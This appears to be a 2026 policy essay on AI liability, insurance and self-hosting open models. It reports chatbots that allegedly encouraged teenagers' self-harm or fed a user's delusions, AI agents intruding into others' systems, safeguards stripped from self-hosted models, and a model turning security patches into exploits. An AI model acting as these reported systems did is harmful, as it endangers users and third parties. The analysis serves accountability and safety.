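The national versions also differ. Finland plans to deny manufacturers the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, and Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the presumption that applies when proof is difficult. Lanphear and colleagues, whose readers defend companies, worry that claimants will sue in the country whose rules favour them most. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that only the first judgments will show when a software error justifies compensation.

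In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue in negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims for discrimination, financial loss or a hospital's careless use of AI therefore still depend largely on national rules of proof.

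### What courts have decided

The best-known early decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. He had a contract with the airline, but he won in tort, for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and saw no reason why he should have checked its answer against another page of the airline's website. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

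*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a similar result on a much larger scale. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries it places above search results. Google had argued that users can check the summaries themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". In a pending Ontario case, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

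Schneier calculates that an error rate of about 10% on 5 trillion searches a year would produce 16,000 wrong summaries every second. The figure assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true number is probably lower, and most errors harm nobody. Even so, with this many errors, the German ruling could be expensive for Google if it stands.

In the United States, Section 230 of a 1996 law protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. It may not protect companies whose own models write the text. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in the Axios column *Behind the Curtain*, think AI developers probably cannot use it as a defense.

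The suits against Character Technologies, which runs a companion chatbot service, tested whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in a federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with its chatbots for months, killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its design and declining to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In *A.F. v. Character Technologies*, filed in a federal court in Texas, parents alleged that a chatbot had encouraged their teenage son to hurt himself and had sympathised with children who kill their parents. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit and cases from several other states, including Texas, so no jury decided whether the app's design had caused her son's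 death. That question would have been difficult because courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation.

OpenAI faces similar claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued the company in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had misused the product in breach of its terms. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. It alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her son's delusions about her before he killed her and himself. Adams was a complete outsider, because the estate's case rests on her son's conversations with ChatGPT, not her own. VandeHei and Allen wrote in October 2026 that lawsuits involving AI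 companies in general were in discovery (the stage at which each side must hand over evidence) and headed toward juries.

Yao explains that under California's law AB 316, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability simply by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The claimant must still prove the rest of the case.

### When reasonable care leaves a risk

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne doubts whether negligence is an adequate framework when AI agents harm outsiders even though companies took reasonable care. If a vendor reasonably skips a $250,000 test, for example, the people its agent harms bear the whole loss.

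Negligence also gives the vendor no reason to consider whether to sell the product at all. Suppose it earns $120,000 a year from the summariser. Under negligence, it keeps selling, even though the flaw's expected harm of $200,000 exceeds its profit by $80,000. Under strict liability, it must raise its prices by at least $80,000 in total, find a cheaper way to make the product safe, or stop selling. If hospitals would not pay the extra $80,000, the summariser was probably doing more harm than good.

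The weakness in this argument is that prices do not capture every benefit. If the summariser saves doctors time and they see patients sooner, the vendor cannot charge those patients for the benefit. Strict liability could then drive a useful product off the market. This concern seems weaker for an agent that might attack strangers' computers, because the strangers bear the risk and get little in return.

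American law already imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The activity must carry a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and must not be in common use. A developer would argue that AI is in common use because so many people use chatbots every day. A claimant would answer that the dangerous activity is building and releasing frontier models, which only a few companies do. Both descriptions are accurate, and a judge's choice between them could decide the case.

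Congress could settle the matter by statute. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would create federal product liability for AI systems. On September 30, 2026, several senators from both parties went further and called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that they argued this would give companies more incentive to combat cyberattacks by rogue agents. If users were also liable, a hospital that gave an agent access to its systems would have a direct incentive to supervise it. But unless the law divided responsibility carefully, the hospital would also have to pay for failures that only the developer could have prevented.

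### Warnings as evidence

AI developers talk about the dangers of their products more openly than most industries. VandeHei and Allen argue that this could hurt them in court, because foreseeability matters in product liability and punitive damages depend largely on whether a company knew of a danger and went ahead anyway. They call candor "good for safety but terrible for litigation" and expect companies' lawyers to push for less of it.

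Their column also gives the opposing argument that a developer can present its warnings as proof that it took the danger seriously and tried to reduce it. How well this works should depend on what the developer did next. A company that published a warning, paid for a test and delayed the release until the model passed has a decent defence, but if it released the model unchanged, the warning is mostly evidence for the claimant.

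General warnings probably matter less than internal documents. A chief executive's remark that AI could be catastrophic does little to prove that the company knew its summariser had trouble with heart valves, but a memo from its testers would prove it. The worst consequence of the candour problem may therefore be that companies avoid the tests that produce such memos.

Staying silent about risks can also expose a company to legal claims, because failure to warn is a kind of product defect and a company that sells shares must disclose serious risks to investors. California's SB 53, another statute that Yao discusses, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. The EU directive also gives manufacturers less reason to stay ignorant of defects. A claimant does not have to prove what the manufacturer knew, and the defence that a defect was undiscoverable depends on the best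 knowledge available to anyone.

### Suing before a catastrophe

Negligence and product liability both require damage, so neither normally provides a claim for a disaster that has not happened. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt anyone could sue to prevent one. In federal court, a claimant would also need to show a concrete injury that has occurred or is imminent, which is hard for a risk that everyone on Earth shares.

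In November 2026, four advocacy organisations tried another route by asking San Francisco's Superior Court for an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed by the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems. It cites the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents and many later incidents. It also relies heavily on the companies' own candid statements, such as the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly".

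California's unfair competition law suits this strategy because it lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices without awarding damages. Private plaintiffs must still have lost money or property, but the state's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time to counter the practice, so the four groups may meet it too. If they win, the judge will have to specify what the companies must stop doing, because an order not to release unsafe models would be as hard to apply as a contract clause requiring a model to behave well.

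In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that no company could pay for a true catastrophe, so the prospect of having to do so deters too little. Weil would have courts act earlier, by adding punitive damages in smaller cases where a similar failure could have been catastrophic. Punitive damages go beyond the victim's loss, and courts now usually reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop in such cases.

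As a simplified example, suppose releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, an expected harm of $10 million. There is also a 1% chance of a near miss, in which the same weakness injures a few people and leaves the developer solvent. If a court would award $10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion in punitive damages for the near miss, the developer's expected payment is $10 million, equal to the expected harm. The developer then has a financial reason to reduce the catastrophic risk before anything goes wrong.

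American constitutional law is a serious obstacle to punitive damages this large. If the victims of the near miss lost $5 million, punitive damages of $1 billion would be 200 times their loss. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the victims' compensation are constitutional. At nine times the loss, punitive damages would be only $45 million, which cuts the expected payment to $450,000, or 4.5% of what the calculation calls for. The Supreme Court also decided in 2007 that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, who would include nearly all the potential victims of a catastrophe. A statute could give developers fair notice of such awards, but judges might still strike them down.

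The amount also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If a jury believed the chance of catastrophe was one in 100,000, the award would rise to $10 billion. Experts disagree about such risks by far more than a factor of ten, so awards could vary widely between courts. A legislature or an expert agency could set the estimate instead, which would make awards more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

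Weil's proposal also depends on near misses being more common than catastrophes and having the same causes. A developer might stop its agents from breaking into websites by blocking a list of addresses, which would prevent the embarrassing incidents without changing the agents' underlying tendency to break in. Large awards would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses. The proposal would therefore work better alongside mandatory incident reporting, with penalties high enough that hiding an incident would not save a developer money.

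## When the liable company cannot pay and insurers will not cover

Punitive damages for near misses deter a developer only if it can pay them. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed how much care a company takes when it cannot lose more than it owns.

### Shavell's model

Suppose a company has assets A, and an accident would cause harm H. The company spends x a year on precautions, and p(x) is the yearly probability of an accident at that level of spending. The total cost to society is x + p(x)·H. A strictly liable company instead minimises

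x + p(x)·min(H, A)

because a court can order it to pay H but cannot collect more than A.

Precautions usually have diminishing returns. From society's point of view, the company should keep spending on them until another dollar reduces the expected harm by one dollar, which happens when −p′(x)·H = 1. Here H is the harm an accident would cause and p′(x) is the change in its probability per extra dollar. A company whose assets, A, are smaller than the harm stops sooner, when −p′(x)·A = 1, because it can lose only A. It therefore takes the same care whether an accident would cost ten times its assets or ten thousand times.

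For example, a developer with $1 billion in assets has a model that could cause $10 billion of harm. A precaution costing $20 million a year would cut the yearly risk of that harm from 1% to 0.5%. Society's expected loss would fall from $100 million to $50 million a year, a saving well above the cost of the precaution. But the developer's own expected payment would fall only from $10 million to $5 million, so it does not take the precaution. It would need $4 billion in assets to break even, since 0.5% × $4 billion = $20 million.

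A negligence rule works somewhat better here. A developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so the precaution would save it the full $10 million in expected liability, and would pay for itself if the developer had assets of $2 billion. However, a court would have to know that reasonable care required this precaution. Strict liability is also less likely to deter a company from selling a dangerous product if the company has few assets. The developer would bear only $10 million of the $100 million in expected harm, so it would keep offering a model that earned it $15 million a year.

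In this model, A is everything the owners stand to lose, including the value of the business. Anthropic's $131 billion in cash would cover a $10 billion accident, although Mowshowitz estimates that the company has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. The same cash would cover only about 1.3% of the $10 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example.

Anthropic has warned investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity for a catastrophic incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It adds that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning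 is weak evidence of how likely such an incident is.

It is better evidence about the insurance market, because other figures support the same conclusion. The most detailed account is *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. It cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. That is 3% of the harm in the example and a fifth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

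### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Smaller developers run out of money much sooner. Character Technologies, the companion chatbot company that Megan Garcia sued, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities". The costs were probably the larger problem. By August the company was losing $8–9 million a month, so its assets were shrinking while people were still suing it.

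In the company's December auction, the winning bid for the chatbot platform was worth over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026), and Disney offered another $20 million for a licence and some of the company's legal claims. Only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash, as The News International reports in *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026). The two bids would bring in $44.7 million in cash, less than the company's debts. A court hearing on December 7 and 8 will decide whether the sales go ahead (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026).

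A US bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. Lenders with a claim on particular assets are paid first from the proceeds of those assets. The costs of the bankruptcy, certain wages and certain taxes come next. Injured people normally rank with suppliers and other ordinary creditors, who share whatever remains in proportion to what the company owes them. If the company's assets are sold, the buyer usually takes them free of old claims, except any it agrees to assume.

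Suppose $20 million remains for ordinary creditors who are owed $100 million. A family with a $10 million award would receive $2 million. If the company had sold record summarisers, a hospital with a $1.42 million claim under the negotiated contract described earlier would receive $284,000.

How Character Technologies' claimants will fare is still unclear, and the early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not address the lawsuits. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's settled case in October. Her defendants included Google and the company's two founders (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). A bankruptcy filing does not usually stop claims against other defendants, and Google can pay, but a family whose only defendant is a start-up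 has no such alternative.

Protecting users' privacy in the sale could also reduce compensation. Jones reports that state attorneys general have asked the judge to exclude sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale. This would protect the children whose conversations the company recorded. But the data and models are much of what the company can sell, so excluding them could leave less money for everyone it owes, including families whose children it harmed.

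Liability insurance would help injured people more than higher priority among the company's creditors would, because the money it pays on their claims usually does not go to the other creditors.

### How insurers could reduce the risk

Insurance could also give the developer the incentive it lacks in Shavell's model. A policy covering the full $10 billion of harm would cost the developer at least the expected harm of $100 million a year. The developer would not buy it voluntarily, because its own expected loss is only $10 million. But if the law required the policy, and the insurer charged $50 million less to developers that took the precaution, the developer would spend the $20 million on the precaution to get the lower premium.

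This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. If the insurer can't tell, it must charge $100 million either way, and the developer gains nothing by being careful. The developer wouldn't even buy a $3 million measure that halved the risk, though it would have done so without insurance. Economists call this loss of incentive moral hazard.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists ways for insurers to limit moral hazard. They can leave part of each loss with the customer, price each customer individually, inspect customers, make cover depend on safety practices, and refuse to pay when a customer breaks the policy's terms. They can also fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard that cover creates.

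Insurers sometimes influence safety practices. Fire insurers founded the US National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments still write its model codes into law. American car insurers funded an institute whose crash tests have influenced vehicle design for decades.

Cyber insurance, which covers hacking and data breaches, is a less encouraging precedent. CSIS describes a 2025 study in which Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that it had largely failed to improve security. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced shallow requirements inconsistently, and arguably financed criminals by reimbursing ransoms. They also never had a way to check how well customers protected themselves that was comparable to a fire inspector looking at a building's wiring. Insurers of AI have the same problem, and it may be worse for frontier models, whose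 developers often do not understand why a model behaves as it does.

### Why insurers are withdrawing

CSIS cites an April 2026 report in The Information that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers had filed such requests, most of them using standard wording that became available in January. The insurer W.R. Berkley went further and proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a defendant could lose its cover merely because the complaint mentioned AI.

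Insurers might not use these approvals. AIG, for instance, got permission for an exclusion but says it has no current plans to apply it. CSIS expects exclusions to become normal at the next round of renewals, which is plausible but has not happened yet.

A table by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compares 14 AI risks with eight types of corporate policy. It finds cover available in 13 of the 112 combinations, limited in nine and excluded in the other 90. But a business needs only one policy that covers each risk, and some exclusions are to be expected, such as patent infringement under employment insurance. Bodily injury caused by defective AI remains insurable under general and product liability policies, so a vendor sued by the patient with the narrowed heart valve might still have cover, unless its insurer had adopted wording like Berkley's.

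A few specialist insurers sell AI cover, but in small amounts. CSIS reports limits of $25 million per customer at Armilla and $50 million at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC).

The Geneva Association also assessed generative AI against nine criteria for insurability that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. It found that generative AI fails three and has significant difficulties with five. In its detailed discussion, CSIS identifies the three failed criteria as maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry (the customer knows more about its own risk than the insurer can), but its summary lists loss frequency instead of average loss.

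CSIS illustrates how unpredictable the average loss is by comparing the C$812 that Air Canada paid over its chatbot's wrong advice to a passenger with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because an insurer would price the two risks separately. The objection about information asymmetry is stronger. In a 2025 survey, the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, found that insurers often do not know whether a customer uses AI. They know even less about frontier models that developers release only to selected users. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers of such models must "price uncertainty rather than risk".

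#### Correlated losses

The maximum possible loss is a problem because many customers use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $5 million because of its record summariser. The insurer expects to pay $50 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total is at most $100 million in more than 99.8% of years.

Now suppose all the hospitals use the same model and only a shared flaw can cause the loss. The insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $5 billion in the other. Its average annual payment is still $50 million, but it must have $5 billion available instead of $100 million. If investors want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, annual premiums must total $450 million instead of $58 million. Each hospital would pay $450,000 a year to insure an expected loss of $50,000.

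Real losses would fall between these extremes, because hospitals configure their software differently and some doctors would notice the error. Still, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". AI agents may add to this concern, and in July 2026 Verisk, whose subsidiary writes much of the industry's standard policy wording, confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for such agents.

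CSIS quotes the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who predicted in May 2026 that fears about insurability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyber insurance. They are probably right about ordinary claims, which become easier to price as data accumulates. But even with more data, many failures could still happen at once, and the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature.

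### Making developers insure one another

Trout proposes a law that would require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised mutual. A mutual is an insurer that its customers own, so they share its losses. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and could benefit from such a law, but says that the company did not fund the research.

Trout would keep the mandate narrow by leaving out routine risks, having found that insurance can do little to improve safety where market forces already encourage care. A hospital that receives bad summaries can change vendors, but strangers whose computers an AI agent attacks can't put the same pressure on the agent's vendor because they aren't its customers.

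Trout would also bar developers from meeting the requirement with a pure captive, an insurance company that a single developer owns and uses to insure itself. According to CSIS, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives. A captive adds little to what victims can collect, because its money comes from the developer, unless it buys cover from outside insurers.

In the worked example, the developer has $1 billion of its own and will take the precaution only if it has at least $4 billion at stake. The mandate would have to require at least $3 billion of additional cover, ten times OpenAI's reported cover, with a premium that fell as the risk fell. In a mutual of six developers, the other five could provide this by promising $600 million each. Each would have a strong reason to inspect the sixth, and their engineers would know what to look for. A single mutual would also have no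 competitor offering cheaper cover with weaker safety conditions.

The mutual would find it hard to set the right premium. Suppose it believed the yearly risk was 0.1% and the precaution would halve it. Even with the full $10 billion insured, the precaution would reduce the expected loss by only $5 million a year, so no premium discount based on that estimate would justify spending $20 million. A tenfold underestimate of the risk would therefore keep the mandate from working. An error that large is quite possible for an accident that has never happened, though the mutual could correct its estimate as it learned from inspections and near misses.

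Six members are also too few to spread risk well, particularly if they share training methods and could fail together. Because they compete, they may not want each other's inspectors to see unreleased models. Established members might set admission conditions that keep new developers out. A regulator could oversee admission, and outside inspectors could keep findings confidential, but the mutual would then need more public supervision than an ordinary insurer.

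### A public backstop and licensed verifiers

CSIS proposes a backstop, meaning government money for catastrophic losses that private insurance cannot cover. It would be modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed after private insurers declined to cover nuclear power on their own. Each nuclear plant operator carries private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a shared fund. The federal government provides a backstop for losses that exceed both.

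A July 2026 report led by AIUC, with co-authors from other insurance companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, sketches an AI version. As CSIS describes it, private cover would pay roughly the first $500 million, and an industry fund would provide an amount in the low tens of billions. Suppose five developers share the fund equally, all can pay, and one of them causes $10 billion of harm. That developer is responsible for the first $500 million and a fifth of the remaining $9.5 billion, or $2.4 billion. The precaution would reduce its expected cost by $12 million a year (0.5% × $2.4 billion), still less than the $20 million price. The other four would together save an expected $38 million a year if it took the precaution, so they have good reason to insist on it.

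Government money could weaken these incentives if developers expect it to rescue them without charge. CSIS would therefore use it only after the industry's money runs out, and it recommends waiting until a national database of AI incidents has produced enough data to set the amounts. The government could also charge developers a yearly fee based on their risk. The Price-Anderson Act also caps the nuclear industry's total liability, and Congress has promised only to decide what to do about losses above the cap. An AI version should probably not copy this cap, because it would weaken deterrence as limited assets do in Shavell's model.

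CSIS also acknowledges that the nuclear comparison is imperfect. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places under one regulator, whereas companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. A hospital's losses might come from the model, the record software or a doctor's mistake, so officials would need a clear rule for when many small losses count as one AI catastrophe. Vague wording can lead to expensive disputes. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a loss of about $1.4 billion.

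Insurers or other developers can insist on precautions only if someone checks them. CSIS recommends that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems against measurable standards. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, funded the CSIS report. Connecticut enacted a voluntary version in June 2026 and will license up to five verifiers in a pilot from July 2027. A draft bill in Congress would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed verifier within a year of enactment and every six months after that.

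Gabriel Weil, who proposed the punitive damages for near misses, objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, securities issuers shopped around for credit rating agencies that would give them good ratings, and Weil expects AI developers to behave similarly. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public licence, and that both the Connecticut law and a bill in Ohio bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules help, but a verifier that wants repeat business would still have a reason to be lenient. It would be safer if the insurer, the mutual or the regulator chose the verifier and charged the developer.

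The legal reward for passing verification also needs care. In Connecticut, verification counts as evidence in a lawsuit. The Ohio bill would go much further and presume that a verified developer is not liable for harm in the category that the verifier checked. To rebut this presumption, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the developer had intentionally done wrong, materially misled the verifier or concealed a serious risk discovered later. A developer that was merely careless would probably owe nothing, however much money it had. To make up for this, verification would have to prevent at least as much harm as the threat of a lawsuit would have, and the injured patient would bear the losses from the verifier's mistakes.

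## What running a model on your own hardware secures

A hospital that runs a model itself does not depend on a vendor staying solvent to keep its records private or its service running, but it needs staff who can do the vendor's work. That work has eight steps, and most of them protect against at least one of the six failures described at the start.

| Step | What it protects against |
|---|---|
| Choose an open-weight model | Withdrawal, because no developer can recall the hospital's copy |
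| Check the download against the developer's fingerprint | Model substitution, including tampering on the way |
| Provide hardware | Data leaks through the vendor; interruptions at the vendor |
| Serve the model | Unannounced changes, because the hospital's staff choose the settings |
| Restrict access | Data leaks through outsiders and curious employees |
| Test | Some of the bad behaviour of a genuine model |
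| Monitor | Bad behaviour that the tests missed, and some of the harm to patients |
| Patch | Data leaks through known security flaws |

None of these steps helps when the harm exceeds what anyone can pay. Self-hosting makes this problem slightly worse because it removes a company the patient could have sued.

### Getting a genuine copy

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US government testing centre CAISI, it was probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. Its MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell it, but the model is not fully open. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* explains that most popular open-weight models do not meet the definition of open source, which requires developers to disclose training code and data. A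 hospital can therefore run and modify such a model without being able to check what data it was trained on.

Staff check the download by computing a fingerprint of each file and comparing it with the one the developer published. Changing a single character of a file changes its fingerprint, so a match rules out damaged or altered files. This check serves the same purpose for a download as a commitment does for a hosted model. But a match only proves that the hospital has the file the publisher posted, and the publisher may be an impostor.

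On May 7, 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a malicious repository on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a name likely to appeal to anyone who handles patient records. The description matched OpenAI's almost word for word, except that it told users to run a loader script. On Windows computers, the script fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The part of the script that fetched this program had a name suggesting that it verified fingerprints.

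The fake reached the top of the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated that number, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the page had names that fit one of two machine-generated patterns. A related account had uploaded six more infected packages on April 24, several named after popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

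The malware was in the script, not in any weights. A hospital can avoid most of this risk by following the link from the developer's own website, using a file format that holds only numbers, and refusing to run code that comes with a model. Refusing is sometimes inconvenient. vLLM's *GLM 5.2* explains how to run the model with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Its instructions for a compressed version made for AMD's chips turn on an option called "trust-remote-code", which lets the server run code from the download.

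### Running it safely

GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*. At one byte each, they take up about 753 gigabytes. The standard set-up in vLLM's instructions is a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,128 in total. That leaves about 375 gigabytes for the text the model is processing. The hospital would need eight larger B200 chips to process a full million tokens at once.

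A provider can shorten the context window of a hosted model without telling anyone. A hospital that runs a model on its own server sets the limit itself, though it may still choose a short one. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a university hospital in Brussels that runs on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-235B. For each question, the software gives the model up to 20 of the hospital's documents and no more than 50,000 characters. A patient with a long history may therefore have notes that the software never gives the model. Because the hospital sets this limit, its doctors can find out about it and ask for a higher one.

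The Brussels hospital keeps the model and all patient data inside its own network, and the core system works without an outgoing internet connection. Vendors can't leak the records because they never receive them. An employee still could, and a careless set-up may be less safe than a hosted service. The example command in vLLM's instructions opens a network port without setting a password, and the example client program sends the word "EMPTY" in place of an access key. That is fine for an experiment on a closed network, but if outsiders can reach the machine, they can use the model and perhaps get access to the records. Internet scans by security researchers regularly find model servers that anyone can use.

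Testing starts with the set-up. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on servers it controlled, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. This showed that the configuration had no serious errors and that a more compact number format had not made the model much worse. A hospital can repeat that check and then have two clinicians compare 200 summaries with the records, as in the contract described earlier. If the model fails, the hospital gets no refund, but it can reject the model before any doctor relies on it.

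Problems also appear after launch, and users do not reliably report them. In Brussels, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with the assistant in five months, yet they sent less feedback than doctors had during the pilot. Griot and colleagues conclude that routine use discourages voluntary reports and that hospitals also need automated monitoring. Self-hosting helps because the hospital owns the logs it would need to explain a failure.

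Self-hosting also removes the provider's monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic run extra filters on their hosted models, which can block a dangerous request that the model itself would have answered. CAISI notes that people who host an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software.

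This matters little for a summariser that can only read records and write text, but the hospital would need its own filters for an agent that can act on its network. Third parties have the most to lose, since no developer can cut off an attacker who runs a private copy. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk leaves out open models so far. Defenders use open models too, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 in July.

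Patching has become more urgent. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Most programs that serve open models are open source, so attackers can read their fixes too. A hospital that updates its model server once a quarter could give attackers up to three months to exploit a flaw after its fix is published. Keeping the server off the internet reduces this danger, but an attacker who has already broken into another hospital computer could still reach it.

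### How far open models lag behind

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. For cyber skills, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten for earlier open models.

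These averages hide large differences between tests. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 90.9%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 got 42%, Opus 4.8 got 61% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. Developers cannot train on questions they have never seen, so the private result is probably a better guide to unfamiliar work. On medical text, *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* found that the open-weight models it tested were worse than OpenAI's closed GPT-5.3 Chat at noticing when a radiology report rules something out.

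Still, a six-month lag is not much for a record summariser. The summariser that doctors tested at UC San Diego ran on a model that was already 17 months old. A hospital that installed the best open model once a year would be between about six and 18 months behind the frontier.

### What it costs

The Brussels hospital paid $400,000 for a server with eight H200 chips. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) calculates that a server with eight newer B300 chips costs $1.013 million over five years, or about $203,000 a year, including power, cooling and maintenance.

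Renting avoids the initial payment but costs more if the machine runs all year. According to Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave charged $50.44 an hour for eight H200s in July 2026. At that rate, a full year costs about $442,000. Rents for the newest chips have also risen. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $5.45 per chip-hour in November 2026, up from $2.12 two years earlier. A hospital that rents also has to trust the machine's owner, unless the hardware can attest to what it is running.

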